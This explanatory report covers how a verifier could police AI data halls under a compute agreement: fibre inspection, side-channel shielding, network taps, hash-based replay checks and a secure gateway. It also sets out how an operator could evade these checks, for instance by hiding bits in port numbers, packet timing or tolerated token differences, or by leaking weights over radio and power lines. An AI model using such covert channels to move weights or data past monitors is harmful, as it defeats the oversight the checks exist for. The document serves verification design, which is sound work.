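Public evidence puts reinforcement learning at a substantial share of total training computing, but less than half. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports, from a developer's own accounts, that reinforcement learning took about 1.4 million chip-hours. That was 17 per cent of the total, excluding the computing used to generate data beforehand. Most of the reinforcement learning hours went to writing attempts. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses experiments on small models to estimate how best to divide a fixed budget. The estimated best share for reinforcement learning rises from about 20 per cent for a model with 50 million weights to 28 per cent for one with 680 million.

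Leading companies may spend a larger share. Kourabi and Patel, industry analysts at SemiAnalysis, write in *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026) that the laboratories are "laser focused" on increasing it. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a company blog post, reports second-hand that Cursor, which makes programming tools, spent more on reinforcement learning for one model than it had cost to pretrain the base model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* cautions that public data on scaling up reinforcement learning are thin. Reporting is also inconsistent, and Wilhelm, in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026), asks researchers to state separately what they spend on generating attempts, updating weights and scoring. A verifier would need the same breakdown to estimate how much of a run could move into a sealed hall.

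Even a small share matters for an agreement, because an operator who starts from a model that predates the agreement can skip pretraining and use all the new computing for reinforcement learning. Caps that block pretraining would then protect only against entirely new base models.

### Synthetic data, added weights and small experiments

A model in the hall can also write text for another model to learn from. This needs even less communication, because the model writing the text doesn't change, so no new weights have to come in. The example hall could generate a trillion tokens in less than two days and send them out as about 2 terabytes of compact text, without exceeding its normal outgoing traffic. Scher and Thiergart warn that caps might not slow training much if most of the computing it requires shifted to producing such data.

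The hidden site still has to train on the text, which limits this route. Training on a token takes three times as many operations as writing it if both models are the same size. To reduce its share of the computation to about 5 per cent, the hidden site could, for instance, keep one token in six and train a model a tenth as large as the one that writes the text. Synthetic data therefore suits an operator who wants a small, capable model more than one who wants to surpass the model that writes the text.

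LoRA also reduces the data sent between sites in ordinary shared training, since they need to exchange gradients only for the added weights. Two halls training a rank-16 set of these weights for Llama would exchange 1.25 gigabytes per step instead of 810. At 66 MB/s this takes 19 seconds, about three times as long as one of Meta's training steps, so exchanging once every few steps would remove the delay. For a pod capped at 1 Mb/s, an exchange would take 2.8 hours.

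LoRA is more limited in what it can teach a model. *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) notes that a lower rank restricts the changes a model can learn, and proposes training at a high rank while sending low-rank updates to the chips that write attempts. Sarbakysh and Moskvin want researchers to test whether LoRA could also work for pretraining.

Research may fit under a cap. Clymer points out that a developer could train thousands of small models, one per rack, and send out only the results. A table of test scores takes up a few kilobytes, so no cap that allows text could block it.

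### Controlling what comes in

For shared pretraining, it is useful to cap outgoing data because answers contain less data than questions. The reverse is true for reinforcement learning, so a verifier also has to cap incoming data. Users' questions need up to 85 KB/s per pod. An incoming cap at that level would increase the time to receive 8.1 gigabytes of changed weights from 18 hours to 26. To make a LoRA update take a month to arrive, the cap would have to be about 480 bytes per second, less than 1 per cent of what users need.

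If questions could be compressed to one bit per token, which Scher and Thiergart think possible, a cap of 5 KB/s would be enough for users, and a LoRA update would take nearly three days. Users would notice little except some extra delay. They would lose much more if the verifier banned images, but images are hard to accommodate. Lucid Computing estimates 30–60 MB/s for a rack that mostly reads images, and a cap that high would let the changed weights through in two to five minutes. Users who send photographs or scanned documents, or whose AI agents read screenshots, would need separate halls with stricter supervision.

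A trusted server that loads only models on an approved list, at set times, would close the quickest route for illicit weights without slowing the model's answers. Users would wait longer for new versions and corrections, and customers with their own LoRA variants would need approval for each one. The list could also reveal a company's release plans to a rival government.

Even with a checked server, weights could still enter slowly among the questions. Clymer proposes regularly erasing the chips' memory and reloading an approved model, which would erase any partly delivered update. This works better against full updates than against LoRA. After each wipe, the operator has to resend every change made since the approved model, and Miahi and Belilovsky cite earlier findings that reinforcement learning eventually changes 5 to 30 per cent of the weights. For Llama that is roughly 40 to 240 gigabytes,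 which would take 4 to 22 days to send at 1 Mb/s, so a daily wipe would be enough. A LoRA set stays at 1.25 gigabytes however long it trains, so the wipes would have to come more often than every 2.8 hours.

Clymer suggests wiping memory every few minutes. Reloading Llama over a 100 Gb/s line takes 65 seconds, so users would lose more than a fifth of the hall's capacity with a wipe every five minutes and about 2 per cent with an hourly wipe. Each wipe would also erase the stored state of conversations in progress, so the chips would have to process those conversations again. Clymer doubts that wiping is practical, because even 0.01 per cent of a rack's memory could hide a small model.

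The alternative is to check content instead of volume. A replay check on recorded traffic would reveal attempts written by an unapproved model, provided it allowed few unexplained differences. Clymer reports that prototypes tolerate differences in about 1 per cent of the output, and an operator could use that margin to send out the best attempts. He would reduce the margin to 0.01 per cent.

He also suggests comparing the computing needed for the declared answers with the hall's capacity. If the answers need more than 95 per cent of it, the hall has little left for anything else. Users would pay for the machines that re-run their requests, and some of their private text might pass through those machines. The operator would also have to account for chips that are idle at quiet times.

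Neither check would catch synthetic data written by an approved model, because the answers would be exactly what the declared model produces from the declared questions, and the amount of computing would match the declared work. To object, a verifier would have to know who asked for the text and what they meant to do with it.

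## Inspecting the building for every data path

Taps and caps don't affect a line that inspectors missed, so someone has to search the building for every data path. Cankaya leaves this search as a separate engineering problem. A single missed fibre would be enough for joint training, because an ordinary 100 Gb/s link carries almost a thousand times the 105 Mb/s (13.1 MB/s) that low-communication training needs in the worked Llama example.

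### Finding every way in

Inspectors would start with the operator's drawings and check them against the building. They would walk along both sides of the outer walls, look at the roof and the space under the floor, and number every opening, including those for power, coolant and air. They would follow the cables from each opening along their trays to the equipment they connect to. They would ask the operator to explain any cable that disappears into a wall and any tray that holds more cables than the drawings show.

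Most outside fibre arrives in a meet-me room, where telecoms carriers connect their cables to the building's own. Inspectors can compare the operator's list of links with the carriers' own records, which can reveal links the operator left out. The records can't prove that the operator's list is complete, because a carrier may answer to the same government as the operator, and its records won't include fibre that the operator laid itself.

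Governments already do similar work for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. In the US, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020) calls for minimal openings in the outer walls and recommends that electrical supplies enter at a single point. Pipes and cables that serve other parts of the building may not cross the room without approval. Builders must fill and cap any spare conduit. Air ducts with an opening larger than about 620 square centimetres generally need bars or grilles, with a hatch through which inspectors can see them. The accreditation checklist calls for a floor plan showing the location and size of every duct through the perimeter.

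An AI hall is harder to seal than an office because a hall of 100,000 chips draws more than 100 megawatts, which has to come in through cables and leave as heat. The verifier could still insist on a single entry point for data, since the hall needs few data cables.

Having inspectors present during construction, before the walls are closed, would help. When the United States uses uncleared workers to build secure rooms abroad, it generally has trained observers watch them. If a secure facility expands into previously uncontrolled space, the rules require "maximum demolition" there first. A verifier could ask for observers at new halls, but could hardly strip the walls and floors of a hall already in use, so some uncertainty about that building would remain however carefully inspectors checked the equipment.

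### Tracing a fibre

An optical time-domain reflectometer shows where a fibre goes. It sends short pulses of light into one end and times the faint light that comes back. Glass scatters a little light along its whole length, so an undamaged fibre gives a smoothly falling line on the screen. A splice or a sharp bend appears as a small drop, a connector as a spike, and the end of the fibre as a final spike followed by noise. The instrument converts time into distance:

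distance = speed of light × return time ÷ (2 × refractive index of the glass)

Glass fibre has a refractive index of about 1.47, so a reflection that returns 10 microseconds after the test pulse has come from a point about 1 kilometre away. If the drawings show a fibre ending at a panel 80 metres away but the reflectometer trace continues for 40 kilometres, the inspectors have found a boundary link.

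The test works only on fibres that the inspectors have already found, and the operator usually has to disconnect them first. It also can't reach past a device that receives the light and sends it on, so inspectors have to repeat the test on the other side of the device.

A trace is most useful as a baseline for later visits. *Protected Distribution Systems* (2015), from the US government's Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), sets rules for cables that carry unencrypted secrets through less secure areas. Where the equipment and expertise are available, inspectors must record a line's electrical characteristics as soon as it is installed, for example with a reflectometer for copper cable. At later inspections, they must compare new readings with the old ones to look for tampering.

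### Why a count of fibres doesn't give the capacity

Equipment can send many colours of infrared light through one fibre, each carrying its own data. Commercial long-distance systems put 80 or more colours on one pair of fibres. At 400 Gb/s per colour, 80 colours carry 32 terabits per second (Tb/s). The same pair would look identical with one older 10 Gb/s transmitter, though it would carry 3,200 times less data.

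An inventory therefore has to include the equipment at the hall's end of each fibre. The main items are the transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back, and the multiplexers, which combine the colours of light. Inspectors would record each device's model and serial number and seal the ports, because an operator can replace a transceiver in a minute without touching the cable.

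The verifier could also own the last piece of equipment on each outgoing link. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) suggests that the verifier's device receive the operator's light at the boundary, turn it into an electrical signal and send it on as new light. None of the operator's light would then get out, and the verifier's transceivers would determine the link's capacity. A pod that only serves users would need a handful of these transceivers. Pretraining across pods would need hundreds per pod, which would cost a few per cent as much as the servers.

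Where that is too expensive, MIRI would use passive taps that check a few links at a time for unexpected light. It suggests keeping the sensors' capabilities secret so that operators can't tell what the sensors would miss. This secrecy conflicts with the operator's own security, which in Cankaya's design depends partly on inspecting openly published plans for the taps.

Unused strands also matter because anyone who connects equipment to both ends of one creates a new link. Laying a cable costs far more than the extra glass, so companies install many more strands than they need, and some cables hold thousands. The verifier could have the spare strands cut where the cable enters the hall and seal the stubs. It could instead lock the uncut ends in a sealed box, which would let the operator expand later but add another seal to check.

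A large site needs few active fibres at its edge. Cankaya estimates that a site with 200,000 chips needs at least 600 Gb/s, which two 400 Gb/s links could carry. Even a hundred times as much traffic would need only about 150 such links. By his figures, the links between groups of 256 chips inside the same site would use roughly 200,000 fibres. These are engineering estimates, and real sites may have more edge links for backup or for traffic that the estimates omit. But the estimates suggest that inspectors could check each active fibre at the edge, which would be impractical inside the hall.

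### Keeping the inventory accurate

The CNSS rules emphasise detecting a break-in over preventing one, so they also suggest how to notice later changes. The cable runs through pipe or ducting in plain view, marked at least every 3 metres. Inside a building, the sturdier kind of pipe is mounted at least 2.5 centimetres from the walls so that inspectors can see behind it. Installers seal every joint permanently. Between buildings, the pipe is generally buried at least a metre deep, and in riskier places it is also encased in concrete.

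For the most sensitive data in those places, inspectors walk the whole route at four random times a day and examine it more thoroughly four times a year. They check serial numbers on seals, open the junction boxes and use mirrors to look behind the pipe. The rules require an alarm for any part of the route that is out of sight, and guards must reach the spot within 15 minutes. STIG Viewer's *Protected Distribution System (PDS) Construction* (2026), a US defence checklist from June 2026, still applies these rules to cables above ceilings, under floors and inside walls, but replaces the daily walks with an alarm test at least once a week.

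These rules assume an honest owner and a hostile outsider. In a sealed hall, the owner is the suspect and also employs the people who maintain the cables, so the verifier would need its own inspectors or guards and would have to keep the baseline readings and seal numbers itself. The inspections would also aim to find new cables rather than protect known ones. A bare strip along the inside of the outer wall, crossed only by marked cables, would make a new cable easy to see. Inspectors could walk the strip several times a day.

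### Paths that need no data cable

Radio, light, sound and power cables can also carry data. The following table shows how long each would take to send one compressed update of 8.12 gigabytes in the Llama example, where the sites exchange updates every 620 seconds. The first three rows use typical speeds for commercial equipment. The middle rows use laboratory results and estimates that MIRI collected, and the last row comes from Cankaya.

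| Path | Data rate | Time for one update |
|---|---|---|
| Point-to-point radio or light beam | 1–10 Gb/s | 6 seconds to about 1 minute |
| Cellular terminal, uploading | 10–100 Mb/s | 11 minutes to 2 hours |
| Satellite terminal, uploading | 10–40 Mb/s | 27 minutes to 2 hours |
| Sound through 6 cm of steel | 17 Mb/s | 1 hour |
| Signals on power cables | at least several Mb/s | a few hours or less |
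| Ultrasound through 6 m of air | 180 kb/s | 4 days |
| Radio leakage from memory chips, through a 15 cm concrete wall | 100 kb/s | 7.5 days |
| Radio leakage from memory chips, 3 m away | 1 kb/s | 2 years |

Only the first three could carry data all the way out of the building fast enough for joint training. A single radio or light beam is fast enough, and so are a few cellular or satellite terminals combined. All of them need an antenna or a clear line of sight, so inspectors would check the roof and windows and sweep the site with radio receivers. Solid walls block light, and metal shielding blocks radio.

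Sound is harder to judge, and so are power cables. The steel result comes from purpose-built devices on clean, flat metal, and the sound crossed only a few centimetres. Such a signal might get data out of one rack, but it would need another path to leave the building. Power cables leave the building, and MIRI gives only a lower limit for how fast special equipment could send data through them, so a verifier can't dismiss them as too slow. Researchers managed about 1 kb/s without added hardware by varying how much power the processors used.

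Radio leakage from ordinary computer parts is far too slow for joint training, though sources disagree about how slow. Cankaya describes about 1,000 bits per second at 3 metres, falling to 100 at 7 metres, as among the fastest results. The study in MIRI's survey reached 300,000 bits per second at very close range and 100,000 through concrete. The rate through concrete is about a thousandth of what the updates need.

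These slow channels can leak small secrets quickly. At 1,000 bits per second, a 256-bit encryption key gets out in about a quarter of a second, and a table of test results in less than a minute. MIRI calculates that a full model with 70 billion 8-bit weights would take more than three years at 5,000 bits per second. If a thief could compress the weights to about one bit each, it would take a little over five months.

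Disks carried by hand, by contrast, have plenty of capacity but a long delay. A 105 Mb/s link running all day sends 1.1 terabytes, which fits on one drive. But if staff carried updates once a day, each site would have to train alone for about 14,000 steps between deliveries at the speed of Meta's Llama run, seven times the longest interval that Douillard and colleagues tested. Reinforcement learning could make better use of a daily delivery. The earlier example run, which needed 50 transfers of new weights, would take 50 days, compared with 75 over a 1 Mb/s line. A single trip is also enough to remove a finished model.

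Searching people and equipment at the door addresses all these uses of disks. The hall will have to replace broken drives, so the verifier also needs a rule for discarded ones. The US rules for secure rooms require staff to remove and destroy the disks in discarded office equipment, and a hall could do the same.

### MIRI's design for blocking the side channels

MIRI's May 2026 study examines whether a verifier could block these physical paths in an existing hall. Its author spent three weeks reviewing the literature and did not build a prototype. The study assumes an operator with a state's resources who will cheat only if the risk of detection is low. The verifier therefore needs to catch the operator only once, whereas a defender in ordinary computer security has to stop every break-in.

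The design doesn't try to stop every leak. It tolerates a few kilobits per second, which makes it much cheaper. The reasoning rests on the Shannon–Hartley theorem, a standard limit on how much data a noisy channel can carry:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and S/N is the signal strength divided by the noise strength. To hold a band 1 gigahertz wide to 1 kb/s, the verifier has to make the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. It can do this by weakening the signal, adding noise, or both.

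For radio, MIRI proposes a sheet-metal enclosure around each group of eight racks, metal sheets between the racks, and a transmitter inside that produces noise. The metal blocks radio very well, so leaks come mainly through the openings. Cables, water and air would pass through channels with at least two right-angle bends. The verifier would also listen for forbidden signals. It knows exactly what noise it is producing, so it can subtract that noise from its recordings or briefly pause the transmitter at moments the operator can't predict. The operator's signal would have to get through the noise without the sensors detecting it.

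Stronger shielding could reduce the need for radio noise, but it would be harder to install. Some enclosures built to a US National Security Agency specification weaken radio signals ten-billionfold (100 decibels). Ordinary secure rooms weaken them less. According to In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, the specification requires shielding on all six sides, better doors, filters, and special treatment wherever a cable or pipe passes through. These requirements are hard to meet for racks that need strong airflow, heavy power cables and many fibres, so MIRI combines a simpler enclosure with radio noise. Deliberate radio jamming also raises legal questions, which the study does not address.

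Filters on power cables block high frequencies but have to let through those near the 60 hertz supply, so data could still leave at low frequencies. Commercial models typically pass signals up to several kilohertz. If a signal in a band 10 kilohertz wide were 100 times stronger than the noise, one cable could carry 67 kb/s, and the 64 cables of an eight-rack group could carry 4.3 Mb/s. MIRI would therefore also add noise to the cables, which it expects would cut each one to tens of bits per second.

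Air gaps and vibration-damping supports stop sound from travelling through the racks and the floor. Coolant water also carries sound, as well as electrical signals, so MIRI suggests letting it fall through open air into a transparent tank inside the enclosure. This breaks the column of water and exposes any cable in the pipe.

All this would cost an estimated $35,000 to $150,000 for each group of eight racks, or about 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the racks' $32 million cost. With 72 chips per rack, a hall of 100,000 chips has about 174 such groups, so the total would be roughly $6 million to $26 million. The range is wide mainly because manufacturers currently make suitable power filters by hand to order. The estimate covers only parts, at mass-production prices, and excludes guards and inspections.

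If each of the 174 groups still leaked 5 kb/s and the operator could use all the leaks at once, the hall could send out about 0.9 Mb/s. Joint training in the Llama example needs 120 times as much, but the leaks would still be useful for sending out secrets. A 1.25-gigabyte LoRA update could also enter a single group in about 23 days at 5 kb/s.

Nobody has tested whether the combined defences would limit leaks to that level. The study expects states to build a prototype and have experts attack it before relying on the design. If time were short, MIRI would deal with radio leakage and power cables first, since those need no added hardware.

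Inspections may cost more than the equipment. MIRI proposes checking the enclosures often and taking apart a random sample of the hardware. If a fraction p of the racks has been altered, and every inspection finds the alteration when there is one, the chance that a sample of n racks reveals at least one is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Inspectors who take apart ten racks have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one altered rack if a tenth of the racks are altered, but under 10 per cent if only one in a hundred is. Taking ten racks apart destroys about $40 million of hardware or puts it out of use. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding an altered rack when one in a hundred is altered, inspectors would need to examine about 300 racks, worth $1.2 billion.

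Sampling therefore works best against a violation that needs many altered racks, but an undeclared link out of the hall might need only one. The hall in this example has about 1,390 racks, so a sample of ten would include that rack less than 1 per cent of the time. The threat of discovery might still deter an operator with a lot to lose, but a verifier who wants to know that no undeclared line leaves the building has to inspect the whole boundary.

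## Design studies of network taps at the hall's edge

Once inspectors know every line that leaves the hall, the verifier can tap each one. The traffic contains customers' conversations and company secrets, so the verifier has to check it without reading it. Naci Cankaya and his collaborators have produced most of the designs for this. Nobody has built a complete system, though working prototypes of some parts exist. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe taps as "more involved" than limits on links. Much of the extra effort comes after the tapping, when the verifier has some of the hall's work rerun.

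### One message, from tap to replay check

Suppose a customer sends a question to a model in the sealed hall. In the design that Cankaya and colleagues published in April 2026, the message goes through these steps:

1. The operator's gateway removes the encryption that protected the message on its way to the hall.
2. The tap computes a hash of the content, a short fingerprint, and passes the message on to the chips. The answer leaves by the same route, and the tap hashes it too.
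3. The hashes go to the verifier, and both sides record when they arrived.
4. The operator stores the question, the answer and an index showing which messages went into which hash.
5. Weeks or months later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
6. The operator feeds the matching messages into an isolated cluster that both sides trust, along with the model and the settings it used.
7. The cluster hashes the messages again, then runs the model on the question to see whether it gives the recorded answer. The verifier learns only the result.

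The tap hashes every packet that passes, including staff logins, file transfers and other customers' answers, and one hash can cover parts of several messages. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets with one token in each, and two answers of 120 and 70 tokens leave one after the other. The first hash then covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The operator needs the index to find the right messages to produce.

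Larger groups of packets mean fewer hashes to store but more work to check each one. At the extreme, a single hash could cover a month of traffic, and the cluster would have to repeat the month's work to check it.

A check fails outright if the operator can't produce data that match a hash. A mismatch between the replayed answer and the recorded one is harder to interpret, because the cause could be a false declaration, a software fault or a cosmic ray. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from mid-2026, Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every fault as cheating. But if operators can always blame a malfunction, the checks won't deter cheating. He wants both sides to measure the normal rate of false alarms in advance and agree on how to investigate alarms above that rate.

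### What a hash proves and what it could reveal

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns data of any length into a 256-bit (32-byte) hash. The same data always give the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two messages with the same hash, so once the verifier has the hash, the operator can't swap the message for a more innocent one without being detected.

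Nobody can calculate the message from the hash either, but a verifier could guess messages and hash each guess. If each token of a streamed answer had its own hash and the packaging around it were predictable, the verifier would only have to try the 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary. Cankaya and colleagues assume an attacker with a chip as fast as those used for Bitcoin mining, which could try 5.2 × 10²⁰ messages in a month. That is enough to find any sequence of up to 3.9 tokens:

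log(5.2 × 10²⁰) ÷ log(200,000) ≈ 3.9

Real text is easier to guess than random tokens. If only 1,000 tokens could plausibly come next at each point, the attacker could find sequences of nearly seven tokens. Cankaya and colleagues therefore suggest putting at least 10 tokens in each message, or hashing 100 packets together.

Ten tokens may be too few, because a good language model can predict most of a text. Scher and Thiergart think compression could reach one bit per token. At that rate, the attacker's chip could test enough guesses to cover about 69 tokens, although ranking the guesses would take a lot of extra computing. Hashing 100 packets together gives much better protection.

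Random identifiers in the packaging would also defeat guessing. But the operator could hide data in them, so the verifier would want to remove them or control how they are chosen.

### Splitting the light

A passive tap can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together so that some of the light crosses from one to the other. A 90/10 splitter leaves 90 per cent of the light in the live link and sends 10 per cent to the monitor. Engineers measure the loss in decibels (dB):

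loss = −10 × log₁₀(fraction of the light that gets through)

The calculated loss is 0.46 dB on the live link and 10 dB on the 10 per cent branch. With an even split, each branch would lose 3 dB in theory and typically about 3.6 dB, according to *Optical splitter*, a technical guide.

A link works only if enough light reaches the far end. A common type of single-mode link that runs at 400 Gb/s can afford to lose 2.7 dB under cautious assumptions. The following budget uses Cankaya's figures for the parts and assumes 100 metres of fibre:

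| Source of loss | Loss |
|---|---|
| 100 m of single-mode fibre, at 0.4 dB per km | 0.04 dB |
| Four plug connections, at 0.35 dB each | 1.40 dB |
| Light diverted to the monitor | 0.46 dB |
| Imperfections in the splitter | up to 0.20 dB |
| Two splices, at 0.05 dB each | 0.10 dB |
| Total | 2.20 dB |

This leaves 0.5 dB to spare, which is the least that Cankaya considers workable. Running the cable directly, with two plug connections instead of four, would leave 1.2 dB. Even then, splitters could make some links fail. He cites measurements from Meta's data centres in which the received light varied widely between links, and expects a loss of 0.5 dB to cause some of the weakest to fail.

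The monitor's branch also has to be bright enough to read. It receives about 0.1 to 0.2 milliwatts, close to the minimum that the best ordinary light sensors need at this speed, though more sensitive sensors are on sale. The next generation of links sends twice as many signals per second. At that speed, ordinary sensors need about three times as much light, so most passive taps would need an amplifier.

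Single-mode fibre has a core about 9 micrometres wide, which gives the light a single path. It carries signals for kilometres, so it is the natural choice for lines that leave a building. Many short links inside halls use multimode fibre, whose wider core allows cheaper lasers but spreads the light over many paths. Multimode links lose more light and have tighter power budgets, and no suitable amplifier exists for their wavelength. Cankaya finds that a passive tap fits within these budgets only if it diverts no more than 5 per cent of the light and the cable runs directly.

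Copper can't be split this way, so a tap on a copper cable has to receive the signal electronically and send it on, or the switch maker has to build a copying function into its chips. He expects either option to take at least a year before manufacturing could start.

Active taps don't use up the link's light budget, because they resend the signal at full strength, but they add delay, and a broken one cuts the link. The delay matters little at the hall's edge, because users already wait 10 to 100 milliseconds for each token, and Cankaya would have the tap deliberately delay traffic to remove signals hidden in its timing. Reliability matters more, because a cut link could interrupt the work of a group of 256 chips, which by his estimate can earn about $100,000 a day.

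### The Secure Gateway Device

Even when all traffic is recorded, the operator could hide data in parts of it that the replay check doesn't cover. Every packet carries delivery information, such as addresses, port numbers and sequence numbers, and the sender can choose some of it freely. A computer opening a connection typically picks one of about 28,000 port numbers, and that choice can carry almost 15 hidden bits. At 1,000 new connections per second, the operator could send out about 15 kb/s of hidden data.

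Cankaya and colleagues propose a Secure Gateway Device that removes this freedom before the traffic leaves. Its main parts are:

- an active warden, which overwrites the free fields and sends the packets on at fixed times
- two random-number generators, one from each side
- a processor that belongs to the verifier and computes the hashes
- a timing device that belongs to the operator and sends the hashes on to the verifier
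- passive splitters, through which each side watches the other's equipment

The warden sets unused fields to zero. It replaces port numbers and some sequence numbers with random values, because outsiders could hijack connections if these numbers were predictable. Whoever chose the random values could use them to send messages. To prevent this, each side's generator first commits to a number, both then reveal their numbers, and the device combines them bit by bit. The result is random as long as one side is honest. The warden also keeps a table of the original values, about 200 bytes per connection, so that replies still reach the right program.

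Neither side has to trust the other's processors. The operator needs to trust the splitters, pieces of glass that an inspector can examine under a microscope. Proving that a chip contains no hidden functions is much harder. Cankaya notes that arms control researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

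Storage takes up far more space than the device. Cankaya and colleagues assume a hall of 100,000 chips that produces 200 million tokens per second, each sent in its own packet with about 200 bytes of packaging, for a total of 40 GB/s of outgoing traffic. Over a year, the operator would have to keep 1,260 petabytes (1.26 billion gigabytes) of data. The verifier would keep 200 petabytes of hashes if each packet were hashed separately, or 2 petabytes if each hash covered 100 packets.

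The operator's disks would cost an estimated €22.5 million or so, under 1 per cent of the cost of the hall. That covers 45,000 bare drives and one copy of the data. The operator could store far less, since most of the data is repetitive packaging that it could reconstruct from the tokens. Keeping customers' conversations for as long as the verifier might ask for them is a more awkward problem than the cost. Privacy laws may forbid this in some places, and the archive would be an attractive target for thieves.

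The whole design has yet to pass a practical test. Other researchers have reprogrammed a network switch to work as a warden at 100 Gb/s, but nobody has built one in the simple fixed circuits that Cankaya wants for a treaty. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

### Tapping the taps

An operator has good reason to fear that the verifier's equipment will spy on it, because the tap handles readable traffic, including customers' questions and perhaps model weights, and has a communication link to a rival government. Cankaya, in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, calls the taps a critical point of failure for both parties.

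His solution is to put a splitter on each tap's line to the verifier, giving the operator a copy of everything the tap sends. The operator can compute the same hashes from its own record of the traffic and compare them with that copy, so it would see anything else the tap sent.

A tap designed to leak data could still send correct hashes and hide a message in their timing or in small variations in the light. The operator's timing device prevents both by receiving the hashes as electrical signals and sending them on as new light in regular batches. The operator could use this device to alter the hashes, so another splitter sends a copy of the final signal back to the verifier's processor. The mid-2026 design also stops the tap from adding timestamps, because the last digits of a very precise time could carry hidden data. Instead, each side records the time when it receives a hash.

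An active tap could also change the traffic, for example to sabotage a model by tampering with its training data. Splitters before and after the tap would let the operator compare the traffic entering and leaving it.

The replay cluster is more dangerous to the operator than the taps, because it handles the weights and conversations themselves on machines that run complicated software. Earlier versions of the design relied on a cluster that both sides trusted. In the mid-2026 version, Cankaya replaces it with at least three small clusters inside the operator's building. One belongs to the operator, one to the verifier and one to a third party. Each receives the same data and repeats the same work, and a result leaves the room only if all of them agree.

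Even these machines need protection from their own fast processors, which are too complex for anyone to vouch for. Cankaya proposes using a small, simple device to give the fast processor the question but not the recorded answer. A tampered processor couldn't fake a match because it wouldn't have the recorded answer.

Some information could still leak. A machine that deliberately gives a wrong result blocks the report, and the verifier learns one bit from the report's absence. Cankaya would limit how many such faults the two sides tolerate. He accepts that leaks of only a few bits could matter here, whereas far larger leaks from the hall itself would be tolerable. The clusters may fill only three racks, so guards could watch them much more closely than a whole data hall.

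### What the taps would cost

Cankaya bases his costs on the 600 Gb/s of user traffic that he estimates for the edge of a 200,000-chip site. He had no measurements from a working AI data centre, so he multiplied this by 100 to allow for whatever he had missed, and priced the parts for 150 links of 400 Gb/s:

| Part | Number | Price each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmable chips for hashing | 150 | $5,000 | $750,000 |
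| Transceivers | 300 | $450 | $135,000 |
| All parts | | | $885,000 |

xAI's Colossus 1, a site of this size, cost about $9.3 billion. The parts would cost roughly 0.01 per cent of that, and even at ten times the price they would come to only about 0.1 per cent.

The estimate leaves out engineering, installation, spare units, guards and the replay clusters. Disks alone would cost far more than the taps. If storage grows in proportion to the number of chips, the site would need about €45 million of disks to store a year's traffic in the most wasteful format.

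Tapping the links inside the hall costs more than tapping those at its edge, mainly because the inside links carry much more data. The links between one group of 256 chips and the rest of the site can carry about 205 terabits per second. That is too much to record in full, so Cankaya proposes putting a splitter on every fibre and using an optical switch to select one fibre at random. The equipment would record about 0.01 per cent of the traffic and cost around $25,000 per group, or 0.2 per cent of the group's $12 million price. For the whole site that is almost $20 million, more than 20 times the cost of the edge taps. Placing taps deeper in the network could raise the total to 1.5 per cent of the site's cost, or about $140 million.

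Links to storage servers fall in between. Cankaya gives 0.3–0.5 per cent in the main text of his study and 0.6–0.75 per cent in an appendix. The parts he lists add up to the lower range if the site already uses suitable fibre.

Supply could be a bigger obstacle than price. The world's stock of AI chips is equal to about 15 million H100s, and one optical switch for each group of 256 chips would mean about 59,000 switches. Manufacturers made around 10,000 in 2023. Edge taps don't need these switches, so Cankaya would install them first, then storage taps within about a year and taps on the links between chips over several years.

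Internal taps also miss more traffic as makers connect more chips by copper inside a single rack, because traffic that stays in the rack never reaches an optical tap. Cankaya thinks one of Nvidia's planned racks could by itself train what counted as a frontier model in early 2026. Edge taps therefore matter more, because instructions and results still have to cross the hall's boundary.

### Whether edge taps would expose joint training

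In the worked Llama example, a hall that trains jointly with undeclared compute has to send out about 13.1 MB/s (105 Mb/s) of compressed updates. An operator could send them openly as encrypted files. The tap would hash them like everything else, and the hashes would look normal to the verifier. But if the verifier picked one of those hashes to check, the operator couldn't account for it, because no declared question and model would produce that data.

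The verifier checks that everything leaving the hall follows from what came in and from the work the operator declared. The sampling formula for altered racks also gives the chance of detection here, where p is the unexplained share of the traffic and n is the number of checks. In a hall of 100,000 chips that sends out 40 GB/s, the updates make up 0.033 per cent of the traffic. The verifier has a 63 per cent chance of finding them with 3,000 checks and a 96 per cent chance with 10,000. If the hall sent the same answers as compact text, at 17 bits per token, they would take up 425 MB/s. The updates would then be about 3 per cent of the outgoing traffic, and about 110 checks would give the same 96 per cent chance.

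These odds hold only if the verifier recognises every update it checks. The operator might label an update as a model backup. A hall that only serves users has no reason to send out new models, so the label would expose the update. In a hall with permission to train, the verifier would have to re-run part of the training to check the backup. Staff logins and equipment reports are harder to replay, so Cankaya suggests fixed formats, fewer reports and a limit on details that nobody can check, such as exact temperatures.

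Encryption is an obstacle only if nobody can undo it later. Cankaya writes in his own tap study that operators usually remove customers' encryption before traffic reaches the hall. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the gateway removes it just before the tap. If the content still isn't readable there, the device can hash the encrypted data, and the operator can store the keys and give them to the replay cluster after the connection closes. The two sides would have to generate those keys jointly, since a freely chosen key could carry a message.

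The difficult case is hardware that hides the encryption keys from its own operator, a feature Nvidia is building into more of its systems. Once the connection closes, the content may be impossible for anyone to recover. The verifier could forbid this kind of encryption on tapped links, but customers who rely on it would then lose their protection against a dishonest operator.

A patient operator would hide the updates inside genuine answers. Chips round numbers as they calculate, and the result can depend on the order in which they add them. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this tiny difference can decide which one the model picks, so a replay may not reproduce the original answer exactly. A replay check that tolerates such differences has to accept either token, so the operator can choose between them to send a hidden bit.

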